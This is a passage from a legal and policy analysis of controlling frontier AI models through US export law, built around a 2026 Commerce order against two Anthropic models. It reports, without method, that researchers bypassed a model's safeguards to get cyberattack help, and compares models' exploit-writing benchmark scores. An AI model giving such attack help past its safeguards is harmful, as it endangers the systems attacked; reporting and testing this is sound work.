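Officials would also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. The June order covered both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which HSF Kramer describes as a revised version of Mythos for the public. The government was reportedly concerned that users could get around the safeguards. It makes sense to test weights without safeguards, since anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. With API access, the safeguards are part of what the customer gets. A rule that took this difference into account might lead developers to sell weaker versions of their models abroad, a practice that *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) calls "capability tiering".

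Timing is also a problem, because a model can gain an ability partway through training. If a capability entry applied as soon as that happened, the model file a Canadian engineer was working with might be uncontrolled on Monday and a defense article on Tuesday, before anyone had run the test. The department could start control only after a formal test result, but then the law would not protect a model stolen before it was tested.

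The military-purpose entry would change and disrupt the least. ITAR already covers much of the AI made for listed weapons, as technical data. A separate entry would make this clearer, and would also cover models built for a foreign military but not connected to any one weapon. It might also be the easiest to agree on with allies, since SIPRI notes that the munitions list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, has entries for software and technology. But it would leave out models like Mythos, which are the reason for considering a listing.

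A workable rule would probably combine a compute threshold with a capability threshold. The department could require developers to test any model above the compute threshold, and it could then list only those that exceeded the capability threshold. The rule would still miss dangerous models below the compute threshold, but developers would at least know which models they had to test.

### Whether a general-purpose model can be a "defense article"

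The text of the Arms Export Control Act gives the government considerable discretion over what to list. Section 38 authorises the President to designate "those items which shall be considered as defense articles and defense services". Section 47 defines "defense articles and defense services", for commercial exports, as the items the President has designated under section 38. The definition is circular, and the State Department could argue that Congress wrote it this way to leave the choice to the President.

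Opponents would reply that the power must have some limit, since otherwise the President could designate any product, including wheat. The Act is about arms, and section 47, which defines "defense article" for other purposes such as sales by the US government, refers to weapons, munitions, aircraft, vessels and other implements of war, along with items needed to make or use them. A program that millions of people use to write letters and check homework does not sound like any of these. Congress also passed a separate law for dual-use technology in 2018, and opponents could say that a product with overwhelmingly civilian uses should be regulated under that law.

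Past practice favours the government. In the 1990s the Munitions List covered software capable of keeping information secret, including encryption programs with ordinary commercial uses. Mark and Scher recount how Daniel Bernstein challenged the licence requirement for publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. Bernstein won in the lower courts on free-speech grounds, but Vagle (2026) points out in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is still unclear whether model weights are speech.

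The State Department would also have to apply its own designation test. It could argue that a model that can find hidden flaws at scale provides a critical intelligence advantage, regardless of how many civilians use it. Opponents could cite the anti-jam antennas that the department removed from the list in 2025 after civilians adopted them.

They could also argue that it would be inconsistent for the State Department to list a general model because it could write tools for breaking into computers. Since 2022, Commerce rules have controlled most software designed to deliver or direct such tools, so a model that helped schoolchildren would face stricter controls than a program built only for hacking. The State Department could answer that one hacking tool attacks a few systems, while a model can produce new tools indefinitely. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how reliably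 the model can produce them.

### What a court could review

Under Section 38(h), the designation of items as defense articles in regulations "shall not be subject to judicial review", a protection few federal agencies have.

Courts have enforced the provision. In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), a federal judge refused to review the department's decision that a disk of encryption code was on the list. In 2021, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held, in a dispute about files for 3D-printed guns, that the bar on judicial review covered removals from the list as well as additions. The Ninth Circuit includes California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, so its reading would matter to them.

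The bar on judicial review protects an entry on the list more firmly than it protects a claim that a product matches that entry. In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), prosecutors relied on the department's unpublished opinion that a particular rifle scope fell under the list. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit refused to treat that opinion as conclusive and reversed the conviction. An AI developer accused of exporting a listed model could likewise argue that its model did not meet the description. The developer would have plenty of room to argue under the capability entry but very little under the compute entry. An entry that named "Mythos 5" would leave almost no room, although it would be out of date by the next release.

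Courts can also hear constitutional claims. The judge in *Karn* considered the free-speech argument but rejected it, and Bernstein's case went ahead on the same basis. A company might also claim that the State Department had acted entirely outside the Arms Export Control Act, but courts rarely accept such claims. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited them to cases in which an agency had exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. The Act contains no prohibition on listing software or civilian products.

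The State Department could also list frontier models without warning, because it treats changes to the list as a foreign affairs function, exempt from public comment. In March 2025 the Secretary of State declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of goods, data and technology across the border were foreign affairs functions.

Some courts require more than a declaration. The Ninth Circuit, for example, has required the government to show that public comment would have undesirable international consequences. An AI company could argue that a rule on a mass-market American product mainly affects Americans, and that several months of comments would harm nobody. The government could reply that a proposal would give foreign buyers time to obtain the weights before the controls took effect. That reply is persuasive only if the company has not already published the weights. Section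 38(h) might prevent a court from deciding the question at all.

Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow to keep up with AI. Using ITAR would avoid that delay, but it would also let the State Department regulate a large industry without having to hear from it first.

### The major questions objection

Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a matter of vast economic and political importance. The Supreme Court relied on this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to hold that an old provision of the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency move the country's electricity generation away from coal.

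Mark and Scher conclude that the doctrine, together with other rules of administrative law, would require Congress to pass new legislation before an agency could license AI models. Bullock and colleagues likewise think that a comprehensive licensing system would almost certainly need a new statute, and that the executive should not create such a system alone. Both works concern systems that would control the creation or release of models inside the United States. A listing would be formally narrower, since an American company could still train a model in the United States and sell it to Americans.

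In practice the difference might disappear, as it did when Anthropic responded to the June order by withdrawing both models from everyone. If a listing had the same result, the State Department would have used an arms law to take a consumer product off the American market. A company would have a strong argument that Congress did not clearly authorise this in 1976.

The government would first answer that Congress did speak clearly, because section 38 expressly lets the President choose which items to control and require licences to export them. In the Clean Air Act case, the agency relied on vague words to claim an unusual power. Listing frontier models, by contrast, would apply a familiar power to a new item.

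Its second answer would be that the major questions doctrine does not apply in national security cases. Justice Brett Kavanaugh took that view in a 2025 opinion, reasoning that Congress normally means to give Presidents broad discretion over foreign policy. The Supreme Court has not adopted it. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the court held that the President's emergency economic powers did not allow him to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine and rejected an exception for foreign affairs. The other three reached the same result without the doctrine, and Kavanaugh dissented.

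That decision makes the government's second answer risky but weakens the first less, because the emergency powers law does not mention tariffs, whereas the Arms Export Control Act is about licensing exports. The compute entry would be the most open to challenge, because it would control many models with no proven military use. A capability entry backed by published evidence would have a better chance, and the military-purpose entry would hardly raise a major question.

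However, a court might never decide the question because of section 38(h). A developer would have to raise it as a defence to a penalty or in a claim that the department had exceeded its authority under the Act, and few companies would risk prosecution to get a ruling.

Congress could remove the doubt by ordering the listing. Khawam notes that the defence law for fiscal year 1999 made commercial satellites defense articles and moved control of their export from the Commerce Department to the State Department. An amendment on drones that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would have required the President to amend the Munitions List within 180 days. A similar provision on AI models would answer the major questions objection, although the First Amendment would still apply.

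### Whether ITAR would reach API access

Listing a model's weights would leave open how to treat foreign customers who use the model over the internet without receiving its weights. The government would most likely control this access as a "defense service", which includes helping a foreign person use a defense article.

A developer arguably performs a defense service when its computers in Texas run a listed model to answer a French engineer's request. The engineer gets the benefit and could not use the model without the developer's continuing help. ITAR also treats performing a defense service for a foreign person as an export, wherever the work takes place.

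But "assistance" has usually meant people teaching, advising or repairing. Suppose an American firm flies a listed camera over a vineyard in California and sells the photographs to a winemaker in Bordeaux. The firm has used a defense article for a foreign customer, but few lawyers would say it had helped the winemaker use the camera. API access is similar in that the customer receives only the result. However, the customer also directs the model from moment to moment and can make it do things its owner never planned, which is more like flying the camera by remote control.

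Commerce faced a similar problem in June. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that if a foreigner's access to a model is a deemed export, an export can occur even when the model and the user are both in the United States, and it calls the legal basis for that reading debatable. But Commerce's later letter lifted the licence requirement for exporting "the Claude Mythos 5 Model" to approved organisations and their foreign employees, which suggests that officials regarded access as a transfer of the model.

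Section 38 lets the President designate defense services as well as defense articles, so the State Department could write a rule stating that remote access to a listed model is a defense service, rather than rely on an interpretation. Section 38(h) would shield that designation from judicial review too. If the department listed the weights but not access, developers could reasonably argue that foreign subscriptions remained legal, apart from answers that contained technical data.

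Existing ITAR approvals would work badly under such a rule. A technical assistance agreement, which names the foreign parties and describes the work, might be practical for an allied defence ministry or a large bank, but it would make little sense for a student in Lyon who buys a one-month subscription. The department would need to create a broad exemption for ordinary users, perhaps on condition that the developer kept the weights in the United States, checked customers' identities and blocked the most dangerous requests.

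## The case for using the Commerce Department's rules instead

The EAR allow most exports unless a rule restricts them, so the Commerce Department would not need a special exemption to let a student in Lyon subscribe to a chatbot. The State Department would have to restrict every export of a listed model and then write exceptions. This difference is the main reason many lawyers would put general-purpose AI under Commerce's rules. Commerce also has more experience with AI. It issued a control on model weights in January 2025, and in June 2026 it used an export order against two commercial models.

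### Rules written for products with two uses

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 defines dual-use items as those with civilian applications as well as uses in war, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. The government can therefore control commercial software under the Act without arguing that it is an implement of war. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues that many sales of commercial AI fit this definition, and that Congress drafted the Act broadly to give agencies room to interpret it. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, describes the government's case similarly, saying that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.

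BIS can also change how strictly it treats a product without moving it on or off a list. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) did this for certain AI chips. Before January 2026, exporters who applied to send these chips to China or Macau could expect a refusal. Since then, BIS has considered each application on its merits, so exporters still need a licence but have a better chance of getting one. ITAR, by contrast, has a single policy of denial for China that covers everything on the Munitions List.

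In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules for five other countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Chips going to companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

BIS could write similar distinctions into a rule on AI models. It could require a licence to send weights to Shenzhen but not to Paris, or let a Frankfurt bank use a powerful model to look for flaws in its own systems. It could also create a licence exception, which is standing permission for any export that meets set conditions.

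The 2018 Act requires the government to weigh three things before it controls an "emerging" technology: how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether a control would limit its spread abroad. The first and third concern foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get something comparable from a source that US controls do not reach. For example, if BIS wanted to control a model that is good at finding software flaws, and a Chinese laboratory had already published the weights of one nearly as good, that would count against the control. Under its own test, the State Department considers only military or intelligence advantage.

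BIS must consider these factors but does not have to follow them. Cremean, who applies all three to AI, concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and she believes this is why the agencies have imposed so few. She wants any future controls to be narrow. Her argument therefore supports letting Commerce decide, but it also gives the department reasons to leave most AI software uncontrolled.

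### The control on model weights, January 2025 to November 2026

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS added model weights to the Commerce Control List under the code 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS classed weights with designs and know-how instead of with software. The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips.

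The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to any country, with exceptions for low-risk destinations and for customers who met security requirements (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The rule also set conditions for storing certain advanced models where theft or diversion was more likely. According to Miller & Chevalier (2026), it sorted countries into three tiers, and exporters to the first two would have been exempt from licensing or could have expected approval.

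Open-weight models were exempt whatever their size because, as Tech Policy Press points out, nobody can contain their distribution. The odd result was that a developer might have needed a licence to sell a large model's weights to one foreign company, but would not have needed one to give the same weights to everyone, including foreign armies. BIS could have closed this gap only by restricting publication, which would have raised a First Amendment problem.

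The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Thompson Hine (2025) reported that the department had told BIS officials not to enforce it, and that BIS planned to formally repeal and replace it.

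The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months before it was formally repealed, which confused chip exporters as well as AI developers. The Diffusion Rule had moved a 2023 licence requirement for chips to a different section, and exporters asked BIS whether the requirement still applied while BIS was not enforcing the rule. According to Holland & Knight (2026), BIS's position was that companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and other arms-embargoed countries still needed licences for those chips.

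BIS rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Control List no longer has an entry for the weights of general-purpose models. But unpublished American weights are still subject to the EAR, so embargoes and rules about dangerous users apply to them, and BIS can impose a licence requirement by letter.

BIS never enforced 4E091, so its history provides little evidence of how well a control on weights would work. It does show that Commerce could write such a control that developers understood in advance.

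### Is-informed letters

An is-informed letter takes effect much faster than a new entry on the list because it immediately binds the company that receives it, without public notice or comment. The government does not publish these letters. According to Just Security, Commerce has used them fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, usually to stop sales to particular customers who might be involved in weapons of mass destruction.

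These letters often come before a public rule. In August 2022, for example, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, and BIS published general restrictions on such chips that October. The letter prevented a rush of sales while officials wrote the rule.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their findings reached the government.

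On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the letter as requiring Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

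The letter expressly covered deemed exports, so it applied to foreign customers in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco who had helped build Fable 5, for example, would have needed a licence to keep using it.

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available. On Monday 15 June the company's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department.

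Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions about the order, including what its legal basis was, what evidence supported it, and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models in the same way. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported.

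Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a second letter removed the licence requirement for giving Mythos 5 to listed organisations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change.

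So Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. This was probably because Commerce could name the organisations that used it, many of which run or defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 was for the general public. Export licensing works best when officials can examine a known buyer.

Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick cited Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

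### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's first letter cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that a foreign military's intelligence services could use, but it did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and obtain help with cyberattacks. Sacks wrote that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused.

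Anthropic disputed how serious the weakness was in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the day the order arrived. The company wrote that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It also argued that no developer could make a model's safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

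Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, found the same flaws in tests. The company trained a new filter anyway. It says the filter blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time but also rejects more harmless programming requests. It also says that researchers at Commerce's AI testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were very strong.

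The tests matter because foreign availability is a concern under the Act. If a Chinese model could already do what worried officials, restricting Fable 5 would have kept little from China. But Anthropic ran the tests and had a strong interest in the result. Officials may also have worried that a similar method would expose more of the abilities that Fable 5 shared with Mythos 5. The tests could not rule that out, because they covered only the few flaws the Amazon researchers had found.

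### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown. The first, section 4817 of the 2018 Act, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, in the EAR, lets BIS require a licence if it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

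Both provisions apply to exports, re-exports and transfers. API customers never receive the weights, so the order depended on treating access to a model as an export of the model.

BIS had taken a different view of ordinary software for years. It held that a company exported nothing by letting foreigners remotely use a program on an American server, provided they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, traces this position to BIS opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 and reports that all three were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter.

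Under those opinions, a foreign subscriber to Fable 5 would have received an export only if an answer contained controlled information, and perhaps not even then. The June order treated foreign subscribers the same as foreign Anthropic employees with access to the weights, although those employees could obtain the model itself.

The government can reasonably reply that the opinions dealt with ordinary cloud services, and that BIS wrote them long before a program could discover an unknown flaw and write the code to exploit it. A foreign intelligence officer who can direct such a model for an afternoon may gain as much as one who has a copy. BIS can also change its interpretation of its own rules. Even so, companies had built large businesses on the old interpretation, and Commerce abandoned it in a private letter that threatened prosecution.

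Another difficulty, according to Mayer Brown, is that the EAR define technology as information "required" to develop, produce or use an item. A model therefore counts as technology only if the information in it is required for some item, such as a controlled hacking tool, and Lutnick's letter named no such item. The firm considers the concern about foreign intelligence services plausible, given what these models can reportedly do, but it finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require licences for every foreigner in the world.

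The interim-control provision fits the letter better, because it expressly mentions telling someone that a licence is required. But it covers technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with public notice, which includes the three factors on foreign development and effectiveness. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, what allowed it to skip it.

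Commerce could have put the models on its own list instead. Harvard Law Review suggests that this might in principle have avoided the argument about exports. Mayer Brown points to 0Y521, a holding category for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry, similar to the State Department's Category XXI. In January 2020 BIS used it for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images, and required a licence for every country except Canada. A similar entry for frontier models would have made clear what Commerce was controlling, but a developer could still have argued that nothing was exported to a customer who never received the weights.

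Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise BIS to regulate foreigners' remote access to items subject to the EAR. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending on 30 June. If Congress does not enact it before the present term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Under the bill, BIS would still have to decide which models and users to cover.

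Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill is some evidence of that, but not strong, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt about existing law, and a vote by one chamber in 2026 shows little about what Congress meant in 2018.

Legion argued in its lawsuit that the order went beyond the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The court could have settled that question, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued, which left little reason to rule on them. Similar cases would be hard to win anyway. The Act exempts Commerce's export decisions from the law courts normally use to review federal agencies, so a challenger generally has to show that the department violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Cremean expects courts to uphold most export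 decisions.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing power

The rule that ended 4E091 also deals with remote access, but to chips instead of AI models. Chinese companies that could not import advanced American chips had been able to rent time on them in other countries, because a 2009 BIS opinion had put the rental of computing power outside the EAR. For example, a data centre in Malaysia could let a Beijing company train a model on chips that required a licence to ship to Beijing.

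BIS addressed the renting out of chips by attaching a condition to exports of the chips themselves, rather than by declaring that rental is an export. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know that the centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. If a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, it needs a licence too. Centres that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain one.

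Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure for comparing chips. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as one system count as a single centre, so a company cannot avoid the limit by spreading its chips over several buildings. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks.

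BIS could not easily use the same method for an American chatbot. The November rule works because the chips cross a border, so BIS can attach its condition to the export. A closed model can serve users worldwide from Texas without its weights leaving the country. The rule therefore leaves open whether a foreigner who uses such a model receives an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes its subject as "chips and servers".

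### How close Commerce can come to ITAR

The June order had much the same immediate effect as a munitions listing, but the two differ in which companies they bind and how they end.

| | Commerce's order of June 2026 | Putting the same models on the Munitions List |
|---|---|---|
| Companies affected | Anthropic | Any exporter of a model that fits the entry |
| Foreigners affected | All, until Commerce named exceptions | All, unless an exemption applies |
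| API access | Covered, on a disputed reading of the law | Covered if the State Department treats access as a defense service |
| Engineers' help for foreign customers | No separate control | Needs approval if it is a defense service |
| How the control ends | A letter from the Secretary | An amendment to the list, after 30 days' notice to Congress |

The last row may matter most to a company. Commerce imposed and withdrew its controls in 18 days, but the State Department could not have taken the models off the Munitions List that quickly. It could have issued licences or an exemption sooner, but the models would have remained defense articles. The ability to withdraw controls quickly is an advantage of the EAR if officials act on weak evidence and then change their minds, but it is a reason to prefer ITAR for people who want lasting control of the most dangerous models.

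Commerce can also make more permanent rules that resemble ITAR. Its November rule drops the usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American content, so the control still applies when a foreign manufacturer builds a covered chip into a machine. The control also still applies if the chip's use later changes. BIS adopted both features, which exporters know from the Munitions List, for one kind of product and one kind of customer.

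So the government does not need a munitions listing to stop foreigners using a frontier model, at least for a while. It is less certain that the EAR lawfully allow this. Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated, so no court tested Commerce's claim that access to a model counts as an export. The State Department would have a firmer legal basis if it designated access to a listed model as a defense service. Courts could not ordinarily review that designation. Commerce's position would improve considerably if Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act.

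The most common criticism of the June order is that nobody outside the government could tell what standard Commerce had applied. Rozenshtein calls the letter "standardless". The House members asked what distinguished Anthropic's models from others with similar abilities, what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted, and who would decide. Just Security warned that without wider safety rules Commerce might have to keep sending private orders, leaving the industry and the public unsure what the danger was.

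Secrecy also made it harder to rule out a political motive. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the company was fighting in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order as proof that he had been right to stop working with the company. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' comparable models. This doesn't prove that officials singled Anthropic out, since they had received a specific report about Fable 5. A published test that applied to every developer would have made it easier to check whether they had.

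Officials had some reason to act before explaining their decision. If they believed that attackers could soon use the same method, a public rulemaking would have taken too long and might have drawn attention to the weakness. That is a better reason for a short emergency order than for silence about the standard for lifting one. The commitments that ended the controls were promises to cooperate and report, with no measurable limit on what a model may do, so another developer could not have used them to work out whether its next model would need a licence.

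Anthropic accepted in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set out a fair and transparent process for doing so. Mayer Brown thinks Commerce could still turn the June order into a more general rule by identifying the capabilities that concern it and publishing them as an entry in the holding category. BIS would then have to choose between a compute threshold and a capability threshold, as the State Department would if it drafted a munitions entry.

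## The case against export licensing: would it keep AI from rivals?

A licence requirement protects the United States only if it keeps something useful from a rival. Critics doubt that licensing would do this for general-purpose AI models, whichever department issued the licences. They are right about some capabilities and some ways of obtaining them, but in July 2026 the best American models could still carry out attacks that the strongest Chinese open-weight model could not.

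### Controls without a chokepoint

R Street argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, an object or place that officials can inspect. Officials can inspect a missile buyer's storeroom, but an AI company's customer has only an account and an internet connection. In R Street's view, a commercial API with hundreds of millions of users is not a defense article, and treating it as one would stretch the law far beyond its purpose.

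R Street is right about the current Munitions List, which has no entry for such a model, but section 38 might let officials add one. The chokepoint argument is also stronger for open-weight models, because nobody can inspect every copy, than for closed models, whose servers are a chokepoint. That is why Anthropic could shut off two models within hours in June. Identity checks could help separate foreign users from American ones.

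Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, accept that a model like Mythos could help a hostile actor attack banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed, but they argue that the United States cannot stop such abilities from spreading. It spent three years tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and Chinese developers still moved closer to the frontier. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024. By 2026 they had about 61 per cent of usage among the top models. The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model anyone could download, and advertised it as available across borders.

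These facts are weaker evidence than Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest. Chinese developers might have advanced even faster with unlimited chips. OpenRouter's customers care about price, so their choices reveal little about which model is best at breaking into a computer. Z.ai must also have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, so the order could have affected the model's launch but not its existence. The release does show that customers who lost Fable 5 had an alternative that American export licensing could not block.

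### How good was the alternative?

The most useful public evidence is a July 2026 test of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The test was run jointly by two government AI testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Moonshot released the model on 16 July and later published its weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

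CAISI (2026) describes two tests. ExploitBench, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model earns credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program, and the final step is running any code the attacker chooses. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

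| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32 per cent | About 76 per cent |
| Flaws used to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The American ExploitBench average comes from ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a newspaper report, and the other figures come from CAISI. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier, scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench and on average reached step 11 of the network attack.

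The gap was widest in turning a flaw in well-defended software into full control, the skill that gives the best reason for listing a model. It was narrower on the simulated network, partly because an attacker can try again. If Kimi K3 succeeds once in ten attempts, it would have about an 88 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. But ten attempts are too few to measure the rate precisely. The simulation was also easier than a real attack, because the evaluators gave the model initial access to the network, which had no active defenders and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms.

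CAISI calls the results preliminary. Its evaluators could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The comparison is therefore fair for a rival who has stolen the American models' weights, but it overstates what a foreign subscriber could get from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so an ordinary criminal might get more help from it than from a stronger American model that refuses.

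AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated network, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns that the trend does not show whether open-weight models will match the large jump that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

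*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls the gap "real but narrowing", which fits both sets of tests. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on its wider set of tasks once the weights were public. Developers have released stronger models since July, so these scores cannot show how large the gap is now. In July, an effective licence requirement could have denied a rival help with attacks on well-defended software, but not with simpler intrusions.

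### China's draft controls on its own models

The alternatives to American models depend heavily on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights, and Beijing has begun to regulate such publishing. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, software agents and computing clusters. The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers.

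The ministries invited comments until 15 November. Until the revised list takes effect, they require companies to register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use there or coming under foreign control.

According to *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, a Chinese magazine article (Rong, 2026), a large model would be restricted if it was trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion weights, so it would meet the second condition. Models trained on "core" national data could not be exported at all.

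The draft would still allow most of the trade. CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions* (2026) reports that new open-source releases would receive automatic licences. API access and apps would need no licence, whereas Lutnick's June letter restricted access as well as transfers. A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers. A week after the announcement, the state-media commentary *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026) reported that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing.

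The draft would therefore do little at first to reduce foreign availability. But it would let officials stop future releases by ending the automatic licences. Washington could then no longer assume that a Chinese alternative to each new American model would soon be free to download.

One part of the draft might have an earlier effect. It would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. The spokesperson did not explain whether this would cover a general-purpose model with these abilities. If it did, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos might never be released publicly. Foreign criminals would then lose a possible source of these abilities, but China's intelligence services could still use the model, because export rules do not restrict use at home.

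So foreign availability depends on whom the United States wants to stop. An American model should be compared with the best model criminals can download if the aim is to stop criminals, but with the best model any Chinese laboratory has, including unreleased ones that neither CAISI nor AISI can test, if the aim is to stop the Chinese state.

### The routes by which a capability spreads

A munitions listing would almost completely stop the open sale or shipment of an American model's weights to China, because ITAR's policy of denial would apply. Other routes would be harder to control.

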